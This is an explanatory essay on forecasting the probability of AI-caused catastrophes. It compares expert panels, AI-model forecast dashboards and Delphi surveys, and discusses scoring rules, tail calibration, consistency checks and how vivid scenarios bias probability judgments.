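Multiplying two medians does not generally give the median of the products. Suppose three experts put the chance of an event by 2050 at 30%, 62% and 90%, and the chance that it happens by 2035, if it happens at all, at 20%, 50% and 80% in some order. The medians are 62% and 50%, as in the survey, and their product is 31%. If the experts who think the event more likely also expect it sooner, the three products are 6%, 31% and 72%, and the median is 31%. But if the experts who said 30%, 62% and 90% give 50%, 20% and 80% respectively for the timing, the products are 15%, 12% and 72%, and the median is 15%. Another order gives 45%. Calculating the panel's median for 2035 therefore requires each expert's pair of answers.

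If the forecasters read the condition "if it happens" as "if it ever happens" rather than "if it happens by 2050", the first number in the multiplication should be higher than 62%, and so should the result.

A constant rate of about 4% a year, or one event every 25 years, gives a 62% chance of an event between mid-2026 and the end of 2050, and a 31% chance by the end of 2035. The experts' median answers almost exactly match this constant rate, even though the use of AI is growing fast. Perhaps the experts expect safety to improve about as quickly as use grows, or they may have simply spread the probability evenly over the years, which is easy to do when a question runs to 2050.

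### If progress is fast

LEAP's forecasters also estimated the chance of a far larger disaster, in which AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, under different assumptions about AI progress. Assuming that progress by 2030 is slow and AI remains a capable assistant, the median expert put the chance at 0.08% by 2030 and 1% by 2050. Assuming that AI matches or surpasses the best humans by 2030, the median expert put it at 1% and 5% for the same dates.

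Conditional answers should fit together with unconditional ones. The experts' overall figure for 2050 was 2%. If slow and rapid progress were the only possibilities, that would imply a one in four chance of rapid progress, because

0.75 × 1% + 0.25 × 5% = 2%

This is only a rough test, because many outcomes lie between the two scenarios and medians do not combine exactly. Still, a panel with an overall figure below 1% or above 5% would have contradicted itself.

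These figures are conditional forecasts, so they don't show that slowing AI down would cut the risk to a fifth. Alexander (2026) explains this limit in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*. Rapid progress might be more likely in a world where companies are racing and governments leave them alone, for example, and such a world could be more dangerous however fast AI progressed. The forecasters did argue in their rationales that fast progress raises the risk by leaving less time for laws and institutions to adapt. They disagreed about whether a smaller disaster would first frighten governments into acting.

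### Asking the machines

In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute also began publishing forecasts from AI models, on a dashboard called the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO). According to the institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), AIRO uses the four eligible models with the highest scores on an index of AI capabilities, with no more than one from each model family. At launch these were GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro from OpenAI, and Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 from Anthropic.

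The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) describes a dashboard that collects forecasts from four AI models each week. Each model chooses its own web searches, reads the results, and submits probabilities with a short rationale and its main sources. The headline figure is the median of the four answers.

Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, asked a similar commercial system how likely it was that the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. Within two minutes it had started three helper programs and read 16 websites. After five minutes, having used 212 sources at a cost of $8, it answered 7%, mainly because many separate things would all have to go right. A rival company's system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5% to 10%. The three forecasts were close, but nobody will know until 2040 whether they were right.

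AIRO's main question is how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe that kills at least 10% of the world's population. On 10 September 2026, the median forecast from its AI models was 0.01% for the next 12 months, 0.47% by the end of 2030, 6% by the end of 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. On a similar question a few months earlier, LEAP's experts had given 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100, so the AI models' estimate for 2050 was about three times as high.

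The four models' forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra). Their median was about 6%, which is the average of the middle two forecasts. Since neither of those can be above 7.5%, both must be at least about 4.5%. Three of the models were therefore fairly close together, and Opus 5 was well below them. With only four models, replacing one could noticeably change the median.

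The figure may already have changed. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026), a column posted on 22 October, reported a chance of less than 0.5% by 2030 and less than 5% by 2050, but did not specify which week's figures it used. A fall from 6% to under 5% could result from a newer model replacing an older one, or from the same models retrieving different web pages, rather than from the world becoming safer.

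#### How far to trust them

The best argument for AIRO is that AI models have become good at ordinary forecasting. In July 2026 a model matched superforecasters on ForecastBench, the institute's ongoing forecasting test. Models can also answer hundreds of questions, so the institute can ask every week about disasters of many sizes and with many deadlines. The smaller disasters are useful to ask about because, as Harford points out, people can observe whether they happen, and we might learn something from them about the larger risks.

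According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI, ForecastBench takes its questions from prediction markets and from databases of things like economic statistics and share prices. A model can do very well on those without any special insight into disasters that have never happened. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* argues for combining superforecasters with AI instead of choosing between them. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but averaging predictions from forecasters who make different mistakes is generally sound.

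Alexander reports that both human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026 they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics that year, and it did. If forecasters underestimate AI progress, they could also underestimate AI's dangers, though faster progress might improve defences too.

The institute tries to allow for this with conditional questions. Each model's forecast of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of about 1.4 on the condition that the best AI systems would score near the top of that model's expected range in six months. However, about a year earlier the institute had found that AI models did much worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Alexander says the experts he spoke to in November 2026 still thought the models were weaker than top superforecasters at conditional questions.

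The four models' forecasts are also not independent. The models come from two companies and were trained on much of the same writing. They can also search the web, where they may find LEAP's forecasts and adjust their own. AIRO's 6% forecast for 2050 deserves no more confidence than a thoughtful expert's guess. AIRO is probably most useful for spotting changes over time, provided the same models stay in the group.

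### The Delphi study's higher figures

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, June 2026) reports much more alarming estimates from a Delphi study of 272 experts from 37 countries. The experts considered 24 areas of AI risk, from fraud to weapons. For 18 of them, the experts' average estimate of the chance of a catastrophe within five years was at least 10%. The MIT AI Risk Initiative published a summary of the results.

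The study had three rounds, in September, October and November 2025, and 214 experts completed them all. Each rated only the areas they knew about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for AI systems that people cannot interpret. For each risk they rated, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely each level was to occur over the next five years. MIT FutureTech's *Severity likelihood heatmap* reproduces the question.

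When experts assumed that companies and governments would add no new safeguards, their highest average for the top level was 21.5%, for AI with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or designing weapons. The next highest was 21%, for people deliberately using AI for weapons and cyberattacks. When experts instead assumed "pragmatic" safeguards, both averages fell to 12%, but no area's average fell below 5%.

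Saeri and colleagues did not ask for the probability of a catastrophe in at least one of the 18 areas. They warn that catastrophes in different areas are probably correlated, so the separate estimates should not be combined as if they were independent. If the areas were independent and each had a 10% chance of catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85%. If catastrophes tended to happen together, it could be as low as 21.5%, the estimate for the most likely area.

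They also disclose that the experts who answered were specialists in AI risk with no record of accurate forecasting, and that some had nominated themselves. People may be more worried about the risks they have chosen to study.

The format could also have raised the numbers. People who divide points among a fixed set of boxes tend to put something in each, and an equal split among five boxes would put 20% in "catastrophic". The study also reports means, and Saeri and colleagues found that experts differed sharply over how many points to give that box, so, as with the panel of ten above, an average over 10% does not show that a typical expert gave 10%.

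### How much of the conflict is real

Headline expert estimates of the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2030 include both 0.3% and more than 20%, but they are based on very different definitions of catastrophe.

| Forecast | Who answered | What counts | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP, May–June 2026 | AI experts, superforecasters, public | AI-driven event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | End of 2050 | 62%, 70%, 35% (medians) |
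| LEAP, May–June 2026 | AI experts | AI-caused deaths of more than 10% of humanity | 2030; 2050 | 0.3%; 2% (medians) |
| AIRO, 10 September 2026 | Four AI models | AI-caused deaths of at least 10% of humanity | End of 2030; end of 2050 | 0.47%; 6% (medians) |
| Delphi study, September–November 2025 | 272 AI risk specialists | More than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale harm of another kind | September 2030 | At least 10% in 18 of 24 areas; highest 21.5% (means) |

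Ten per cent of humanity is about 800 million people, 800 times the Delphi study's threshold for deaths. Under a power law with a tail exponent of 1, a disaster that size would be 800 times less likely, so a 21.5% chance would fall to about 0.03%. The difference in thresholds could therefore easily explain the gap between the Delphi study and the forecasts of global catastrophe.

It cannot explain why the Delphi figures are also higher than LEAP's figures for event A. LEAP's experts gave a probability of about 0.62 × 0.25, or 16%, to an event by 2031 that kills as few as 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The Delphi experts gave 21.5% to a catastrophe by September 2030 that comes from a single area of risk and kills at least a million people or does at least $100 billion of damage.

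Part of the answer is that the definitions join their thresholds with "or", so an event has to meet only one. For event A, 50 deaths is a far easier threshold to reach than $100 billion, so forecasters probably had deaths in mind. In the Delphi study, the $100 billion threshold is easier to reach because the alternative is a million deaths, which works out to $100,000 per death. The study also counts damage to things like privacy and democracy, with "global democratic collapse" as one example.

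The Delphi question did not require a single event either, although Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) describes a catastrophic outcome as one event. Losses could build up from thousands of small crimes. Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI reached nearly $21 billion in 2025, and LEAP's experts expect them to keep rising, so the five-year total should pass $100 billion in the United States alone. An expert who attributed most of those losses to AI could call the harm catastrophic without expecting a disaster.

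Some of the disagreement is probably real even so. The Delphi panel seems to have been more worried than LEAP's experts, and the format of its questions would also have raised its estimates. The threefold gap between AIRO and LEAP for 2050 is harder to explain by wording, because their questions were so similar. LEAP is the best of the three sources for event A because it asked about almost exactly that event.

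### Four months of argument

If forecasters disagree because they have different information, discussion should bring their forecasts closer together. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022 with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. Participants first forecast alone, then debated in teams, and the organisers rewarded them for writing rationales that improved other people's forecasts.

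The AI specialists and superforecasters began with very different forecasts of AI risk, and neither group persuaded the other much, although they had four months to read each other's best arguments. The specialists' final median estimate for human extinction from AI by 2100 was about 3%, and the superforecasters' was about 0.4%. For an AI catastrophe that kills at least 10% of humanity, the medians were 12% and about 2%.

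Missing information is therefore unlikely to be the main cause of the gap between the two groups. The superforecasters tended to start from how rarely anything has killed a large share of humanity, while many specialists thought that record was a poor guide to the risk from machines more capable than people. This is the reference class problem again, and no fact available in 2022 could settle it. The forecasters' track records could not settle it either, because the two groups were later found to be about equally accurate on the tournament's short-range questions.

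The institute then ran a smaller, more intensive version, reported in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024), with 22 people chosen because they disagreed. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. Together they looked for questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. One of the best questions they found would be expected to narrow the gap of about 20 percentage points by only about one point.

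The sceptics and the worried group were much closer in their forecasts for the next thousand years, so much of their dispute was about how soon AI might cause severe harm. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the worried group 40%, that AI would severely harm humanity in that time, for example through a major fall in population or well-being.

The long argument over extinction matters less for event A. Past accidents on the scale of fifty deaths can be studied, so a sceptic about extinction can still think that event A is likely. In 2026 the superforecasters were slightly more pessimistic about event A than the experts, who are usually the more pessimistic group.

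## Testing forecasts of events that almost never happen

Forecasters usually earn trust through a record of past forecasts, but a record says little about events that almost never happen. Suppose someone gives a 1% chance to each of 300 independent events and none of them happens. If 1% was right every time, the chance of such a quiet run is

0.99^300 ≈ 0.05

A critic therefore needs about 300 questions without an event to reject a forecast of 1% at the 95% confidence level. This is the rule of three again, applied to questions instead of miles. Rejecting a forecast of 0.1% would take about 3,000 questions.

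Even 300 questions may fail to expose a forecast of 1% as an overestimate when the true chance is 0.1%. There is a 26% chance that at least one of the events happens, and the critic then can't reject 1%. Underestimates are easier to catch. If the forecast is 0.1% and the true chance is 1%, we expect three events in 300 questions. Two are enough to reject 0.1%, and the chance of at least two is about 80%.

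Forecasts of rare disasters are much harder to test when the disasters are related. Suppose a forecaster gives a 1% chance to a deadly failure of hospital software next year in each of 300 cities. If every hospital runs the same program and one fault would strike them all, the 300 forecasts amount to one. A year without failures then has a 99% chance if the forecast is right, so seeing one is almost no evidence of the forecast's accuracy. If the cities instead share ten programs that fail independently, the chance is 0.99^10, or about 90%, and collecting 300 independent outcomes would take 30 years.

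### The cost of being ten times too high

A scoring rule is a formula that grades a probability forecast once we know the outcome. Write f for the forecast, and let y be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The Brier score is

(f − y)²

The logarithmic score is −ln f if the event happens and −ln(1 − f) if it doesn't. Lower scores are better under both rules, and both are "proper", which means that forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe.

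If the true chance is q, a forecast of f adds (f − q)² to the expected Brier score, compared with a forecast of q. It adds this much to the expected logarithmic score:

q ln(q/f) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − f))

| True chance | Forecast | Extra Brier cost | Extra logarithmic cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 0.000081 | 0.0067 |
| 1% | 0.1% | 0.000081 | 0.0141 |
| 50% | 60% | 0.01 | 0.0204 |

Under the Brier score, forecasting 1% for a 0.1% risk adds very little to the expected penalty. Making that mistake on 123 questions adds only about as much as forecasting a 60% chance of heads for one fair coin toss. Anyone competing for a prize should therefore spend their time on questions with probabilities near 50%. Under the logarithmic score, three of these overestimates add about as much as the coin-toss error, so forecasters have more reason to think about small probabilities.

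The logarithmic score also penalizes a tenfold underestimate about twice as heavily as a tenfold overestimate. If a forecaster gives an event a 0% chance and it happens, the penalty is infinite, and later accurate forecasts can't offset it.

### Borrowing from weather forecasters

Meteorologists have a similar problem with storms and floods. A rainfall forecast can be well calibrated on ordinary days but badly wrong about the heaviest rain. Allen, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts*, point out that no proper scoring rule can reliably detect a forecast whose tail has the wrong shape, because errors far enough into the tail barely change the score.

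They propose two direct checks of the tail, and forecasts can pass either one while failing the other. The first is whether extreme events occur as often as predicted. If forecasts over 10,000 days give an average chance of 1% that rainfall will exceed 50 mm, about 100 days should exceed it. The second is whether those events are as severe as predicted. On days with more than 50 mm of rain, the amounts should match what the forecasts implied for such days, so about half should be above the median that each forecast gave for rainfall if it exceeded 50 mm.

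A model that forecasts ordinary events well may still forecast extreme ones badly. In *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models*, Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues (2025) tested three kinds of model, from simple formulas to neural networks, on UK wind speeds. None of them forecast extreme winds reliably. Penalising errors on extreme winds during training made those forecasts more reliable but made forecasts of ordinary winds worse.

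The distinction between occurrence and severity applies well to AI disasters, and Taleb's side relied on much the same distinction in the dispute over point forecasts. But the test would not work for event A, because it has too few outcomes. A weather service gets a new outcome every day at every station, while event A has happened at most a few times, depending on what one counts. The test could work with a much lower threshold, such as AI failures that cost more than $1 million, if companies had to report them.

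### The 2022 tournament, graded so far

Superforecasters and AI specialists failed to persuade each other in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* assesses the tournament's forecasts on the 38 of 172 questions that had answers by mid-2025. Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public.

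Superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI progress on three standard tests and at the International Mathematical Olympiad. On average, superforecasters gave the four results a 9.7% chance and experts gave them 24.6%. For the Olympiad result, a gold-medal performance by July 2025, the figures were 2.3% and 8.6%. The four outcomes are closely related, so a single mistake about the speed of AI progress could explain all four underestimates. Multiplying the superforecasters' four probabilities gives about 1 in 32,000, but that treats the outcomes as independent and can make the forecasts look worse than they were. Both groups also expected green hydrogen to be much cheaper by 2024 than it was, so excessive caution about technology does not explain all their errors.

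Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but it did not clearly beat the trend rule. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. A rule that always predicts "no disaster" is hard to beat in a short tournament because it scores perfectly until a disaster happens, but it doesn't help anyone decide what to prepare for.

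The organisers had hoped to use short-range accuracy to judge whose long-range forecasts to believe. They found no clear link between participants' accuracy and their views on extinction or other long-term risks. A weaker link could still exist, because 38 questions, many of them related, are only enough to detect a strong one. More questions resolve in 2030.

### "Feelings dressed up as numbers"

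In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) had already concluded that such forecasts should not guide governments. They argue that a government that restricts people's freedom, for example by stopping companies from releasing AI models openly, must justify the restriction without relying on beliefs those people could reasonably reject. A probability alone doesn't meet this standard. If two people announced an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years, we would ask for their evidence.

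Narayanan and Kapoor then argue that none of the usual kinds of evidence is available for human extinction from AI:

- **Past cases.** Extinction from AI has no reference class. Animal extinctions and the industrial revolution tell us nothing about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.
- **Theory.** For asteroids, scientists can extrapolate from thousands of small impacts to large ones and calculate how big an impact would cause a global catastrophe. Nobody has a comparable model of technology and government.
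- **Judgement.** Without past cases or a theory, forecasters are guessing, and their guesses differ enormously. In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of AI experts put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of superforecasters put it close to zero.
- **Track records.** Skill at forecasting elections may not carry over to extinction, and scores barely register overestimates of tiny risks.

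A thought experiment with two forecasters illustrates the problem with track records. Both know the true probability of every event, but one of them never gives a forecast below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, telling the two apart would take about a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic score and a trillion under the Brier score.

Those totals are so large because the two forecasters answer different questions, mostly about likely events, and luck on those questions outweighs the small difference in skill. If both answered the same questions, their scores would differ only where the true chance was below 1%. About a thousand independent questions of that kind would then give the better forecaster a 95% chance of scoring better under either rule. Narayanan and Kapoor are therefore wrong that such overestimates are undetectable in general, though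 they are right in practice about AI catastrophes, because nobody has a thousand independent questions about those.

They also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who fear AI are more likely to study it or take up forecasting, and because the infinite penalty for saying 0% rewards forecasters who choose the high end of their range. But someone who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 1%, 1 in 10,000 or 1 in a million gets the best expected score by reporting the mean, about 0.34%. Although that is 34 times the middle value, it is the correct probability given those beliefs, so the scoring rule has not biased it.

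One reader replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor cannot be confident that restricting AI is unnecessary or would make things worse. Narayanan and Kapoor answer a similar objection by placing the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict people. That rule is reasonable in a courtroom, but a government that does nothing also takes a risk. Tetlock and colleagues ask what a prudent US president would have done in the autumn of 2019 if intelligence briefings had raised his estimate of the chance of a pandemic in 2020 from 1% to 10%, and whether he would have been more likely to act if the briefers' forecasting record had been measured.

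#### Does the argument apply to event A?

Much of the argument doesn't apply to event A. It has usable reference classes, and the two tried earlier gave 21% and 40%, about a factor of two apart. Experts and superforecasters also gave similar forecasts, 31% and 35%.

A probability of about 30% is also easy to score. If forecasters gave that probability for 20 independent questions, we would expect about six events. If two or fewer happened, we could reject 30% at the 95% level. Event A can supply only one outcome, and not until it happens or 2035 ends. But forecasters can also answer questions about smaller disasters with earlier deadlines. Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of AI milestones and economic effects for similar reasons.

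Their demand for a justification still applies in full, as does the worry that frightened people volunteer for surveys. We still have no theory of AI accidents comparable to the physics of asteroids. Event B is in a worse position because it has no past cases, its probability is tiny, and a record of accurate forecasts about other things would be weak evidence that a forecast of it is accurate.

#### What are the numbers for?

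Even an accurate probability may not help anyone make a decision. In his October 2026 column, Harford asked what people hope to achieve by exchanging estimates of "P(doom)", the probability that AI destroys humanity. Some forecasts are small talk, and others attract attention or build a reputation. The early economic forecaster Roger Babson did well by heavily advertising the predictions that came true.

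Harford accepts that forecasts can improve decisions when data are plentiful, as with traffic and weather. But he retells a story about a mainframe computer maker that carefully forecast world demand for computing power. Even a perfect forecast might have missed the important fact that people would soon get that power from laptops and game consoles. He doubts that trading P(doom) figures is a good way to start a conversation about regulating AI.

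His criticism applies most strongly to a single number for all of AI. A city planning its emergency services would learn little from a 31% chance of event A. Separate estimates for power cuts, hospital failures and transport accidents would be more useful, even if they were rough, because each kind of failure calls for different preparations.

### Substitutes for missing outcomes

Researchers have tried several ways to judge forecasts of disasters before the disasters happen. The simplest is to ask about smaller events and early signs. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters to find questions whose answers would be most informative about the risk from AI. They collected 75 questions and arranged them in simplified Bayesian networks.

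To see what such a question can and can't reveal, suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance that an AI agent will shut down part of a power grid by 2028. If that happens, the forecaster would put the chance of a much larger disaster at 3%, and if not, at 0.5%. The overall chance is

0.2 × 3% + 0.8 × 0.5% = 1%

By 2029 we would know whether the grid failure had happened, and we could use the results of many such questions to check whether the forecaster's 20% estimates were accurate. We still couldn't check the 3% estimate that links the early sign to the disaster.

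#### Checking forecasts against each other

Some forecasting mistakes can be found without waiting to see what happens. If a forecaster says there is a 60% chance that event A will happen and a 60% chance that it won't, a trader could sell the forecaster two bets for 60 cents each, one paying $1 if A happens and the other paying $1 if it doesn't. The trader would collect $1.20 and pay out $1 either way. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) used the size of this guaranteed profit to measure inconsistency. They applied ten checks to AI forecasters, such as whether they ever rate an event less likely than a special case of it.

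More consistent AI forecasters also tended to be more accurate. Among the most informative tests was the check on conditional probabilities, which requires that P(F) × P(G given F) equal P(F and G). Consistency on this check had a correlation above 0.9 with accuracy. But when Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's answers to make them consistent, its forecasts did not become more accurate.

In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) had more success by giving a second model the reasoning behind each forecast as well as the numbers. The second model cut three measures of inconsistency by 82–90% and improved the Brier score by 9.3%. Without the reasoning, the Brier score improved by only 2.7%. The test used ordinary questions about markets and statistics, so it doesn't show that the method helps with rare disasters. A forecaster can also be perfectly consistent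 but wrong, for example by giving every AI disaster a probability of zero.

#### Predicting the other forecasters

Another approach scores forecasts against other people's forecasts, since the outcome is missing. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes dividing skilled forecasters into separate groups and rewarding each person for predicting the other group's median. If everyone expects the others to research the question carefully, the best strategy is to do the same and report an honest answer.

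The scheme can still produce a bad answer. If three forecasters win a prize only when they agree, all three could say zero without doing any work, and none would gain by changing their answer alone. Karger and colleagues show that this cannot last if hard work leads people to the same answer and everyone knows that at least one forecaster always works hard. Forecasters may also leave out information that they think the other group lacks, or secretly coordinate with a friend. Large teams and anonymity reduce both problems.

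Karger and colleagues tested the idea in June 2021 on 1,284 people, who forecast outcomes such as oil prices, the weather and Covid cases about four weeks ahead. They were randomly assigned to three groups. The first could win prizes for accuracy, the second for matching the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters, and the third through a random draw. The first two groups' central estimates were about equally accurate, and both were more accurate than the third group's. When the comparison also included the high and low ends of the forecasts, the group rewarded for matching superforecasters did slightly worse than the group rewarded for accuracy.

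This shows that the method can motivate people when a good answer can be found, but not that the answer will be right when the evidence is thin. For rare disasters, the ends of the range matter most. The 2022 tournament used the method for long-range questions, and Narayanan and Kapoor warn that future forecasters can now easily copy its published medians. Forecasters could then agree more closely without having learned anything.

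### AI forecasters in simulated worlds

Researchers can run a computer simulation of the same year a thousand times, which they can't do with real history. In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) paused simulated cities, gave 24 AI models a written report on each city, and asked what would happen next. They then ran each city forward 1,000 times with different random events. If a plane crashed in 12 of the runs, they took the true chance of a crash to be 1.2%.

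The researchers asked each model 940 questions about events with a true chance of 5% or less. The average true chance was 1.5%, but the models' average forecasts ranged from 5% to 30%. None did better than always forecasting 5%, though more capable models overestimated less. Some of the error was unavoidable, because the researchers chose these questions knowing that the events were rare. Forecasters who can't tell rare events from common ones will sensibly give both a probability nearer the average.

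The models also had trouble with conditional questions. Lee and colleagues told them one true fact about what would happen later in a strategy game and asked them to forecast again. When the fact should have made a clear difference, the models moved their forecasts in the right direction at least 86% of the time, but they misjudged how far, and on average the new forecasts were no better than the old ones. They did better with a simulated epidemic, where all 23 models in the comparison made some use of the information that part of the population had been vaccinated.

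The models also tended to underestimate growth. In the longest forecasts for the strategy game, the outcome exceeded the models' 75th percentile 56% of the time, when it should have done so at most 25% of the time. The same thing happened with historical measles outbreaks in the United States. *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026) reports the opposite error in more capable models, which follow signs of growth so confidently that they set their upper estimates too high in the more common cases where growth stalls. Scores based on a single threshold miss this error.

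We can't simply lower AI forecasts of real events to correct for the bias found in the simulated cities. Lee and colleagues used the models' lowest reasoning settings where possible and gave them only a written report, whereas AIRO's models search the web. Nobody has shown that a model's errors in a simulated city match its errors about real disasters, or that training on simulations would reduce them. Alexander reported in November 2026 that the Forecasting Research Institute expected to have a better measure of how well AI models make conditional forecasts within a few months. He knew of no studies of how well the models answer causal questions, such as whether a new law would prevent a disaster.

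AIRO's September forecast gave a 0.47% chance of an AI catastrophe by the end of 2030. Researchers would need about 640 independent questions of the same kind, with no catastrophe in any of them, to reject that figure as too high.

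## How vivid scenarios change judgments of probability and concern

We can rarely tell from outcomes whether a forecast of a rare disaster was bad, so it matters how people arrive at their numbers. A detailed story can change someone's estimate of a disaster's probability even if it contains no new evidence. Psychologists have studied this since the 1970s and have found that people tend to overestimate the probability of a disaster described to them vividly, and that they give too little weight to failures nobody has mentioned.

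### The conjunction rule

Adding a detail to a prediction can never make it more probable. Psychologists call this the conjunction rule. For any two events F and G,

P(F and G) ≤ P(F)

Suppose two people read different accounts of event B. One account mentions only the faulty update and the deadly taxi crashes. The other adds that a power cut had turned off the traffic lights and that the updated cars could not cope. Many readers would find the longer account more believable because it explains how so many taxis could fail at once, but it cannot be more probable than the shorter one. In the invented fault tree for event B, the power-cut route had a chance of about 1 in 16,000, and all the routes together about 1 in 15,000.

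### A flood and an invasion

Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, showed that people often break the rule that two things together can't be more likely than either one alone. Their best-known question describes Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cared about social justice as a student. They asked 142 students whether Linda was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement, and 85% chose the second.

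Tversky and Kahneman found the same error in forecasts. In April 1982 they asked 245 students for the probability of several events in 1983. Half of the students judged an event on its own, and the other half judged the same event together with a possible cause. That July, the researchers gave similar questions to 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts.

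| Event in 1983 | Added cause | Who answered | Event alone | Event with cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A flood in North America drowns more than 1,000 people | An earthquake in California | Students | 2.2% | 3.1% |
| The US and the Soviet Union suspend diplomatic relations | A Russian invasion of Poland | Forecasters | 0.14% | 0.47% |
| US oil consumption falls by 30% | A dramatic rise in oil prices | Forecasters | 0.22% | 0.36% |

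The figures are geometric means. Adding the invasion more than tripled the forecasters' estimate, although it could only make the event less likely.

Tversky and Kahneman thought that people overestimate the chance of Russia invading Poland and relations being suspended because a suspension would be quite likely if the invasion happened. Other researchers think that people average the probabilities of the two events, according to *The role of ANS acuity and numeracy for the calibration*. Someone who gives the suspension 0.1% and the invasion 5% would then put the combination somewhere in between, although it cannot be higher than 0.1%. Averaging cannot explain every case, because an average never exceeds both of its parts. In a question about a runner, 48% of students ranked the combination of a fast second half-mile and a mile in under four minutes as more likely than either result alone.

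### Did people misread the questions?

People may have read "Linda is a bank teller" as "Linda is a bank teller and not a feminist", in which case their answers broke no rule. This is harder to argue for the forecasters. The essay *Conjunction Fallacy* points out that each group saw only one version of the question, so nobody had a reason to read "suspension" as "suspension without an invasion".

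Tversky and Kahneman also tested the objection. They reworded the shorter statement to say that Linda was a bank teller "whether or not" she was active in the feminist movement, and 57% of students still rated the feminist bank teller as more likely. In another experiment, doctors ranked a patient's possible symptoms by likelihood. On average, 91% ranked a rare symptom together with a common one above the rare symptom alone. Of the 62 doctors asked how they had understood the question, 60 said they had allowed for the patient having other symptoms.

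Other critics, including the psychologists Ralph Hertwig and Gerd Gigerenzer, have argued that "probable" often means "believable" in everyday speech. One of Tversky and Kahneman's experiments avoided the word by asking students to bet. It described a die with four green faces and two red ones, and offered students $25 if the sequence they chose appeared within 20 rolls. One option was red, green, red, red, red. Another was the same sequence with an extra green at the start, so it could win only if the shorter one did too. Of the students playing for real money, 65% chose the longer sequence, probably because its mix of colours looked closer to the die's.

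Misreading therefore cannot explain all the errors, but wording affects how many people make them. *Why the Conjunction Effect Is Rarely a Fallacy* notes that researchers still have no generally accepted explanation for these errors.

A different objection, which matters more for disasters, is that the question about Poland reminded one group of forecasters that an invasion was possible, while the other group got no such reminder. If a forecaster had never considered an invasion but found it fairly plausible once someone mentioned it, a higher estimate was reasonable. In that case, the group that saw only the suspension gave too low an estimate. The conjunction rule shows that the two groups' estimates cannot both be right, but not which one is wrong.

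### What is easy to imagine

Tversky and Kahneman (1973), in *Availability*, proposed that people often judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. For example, English has more words with K as the third letter than as the first, but most people think the opposite because it is easier to recall words by their first letter. In 2016 the replication project Many Labs 3 repeated the letter study with about 2,900 people and found the same error.

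People often judge how common something is by how easily they can recall it (the availability heuristic). This usually works well, because common things tend to be easier to recall, but it fails when something other than frequency makes an event memorable. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) reports people's estimates of how many Americans died each year from 41 causes. They put deaths from tornadoes at 564, when the actual figure was about 99, and deaths from diabetes at 1,476, when it was about 39,000. Coverage in two newspapers was skewed in similar ways. They ran about three times as many articles on homicides as on deaths from disease, although disease killed almost 100 times as many people. The more deaths the papers reported from a cause, the more people overestimated it, but this does not prove that the papers misled them, because editors may also print what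 readers already fear.

Deliberately imagining an event can also make it seem more likely. *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (Carroll, 1978) describes an experiment run before the 1976 US presidential election, in which students pictured either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who pictured a Carter victory thought it more likely than those who pictured a Ford victory did. In 1982 Gregory, Cialdini and Carpenter reported that students who imagined being arrested or winning a contest came to think it more likely to happen to them. The same researchers asked some homeowners to imagine using cable television and gave others only information about it. About 47% of the first group later subscribed, compared with about 20% of the second.

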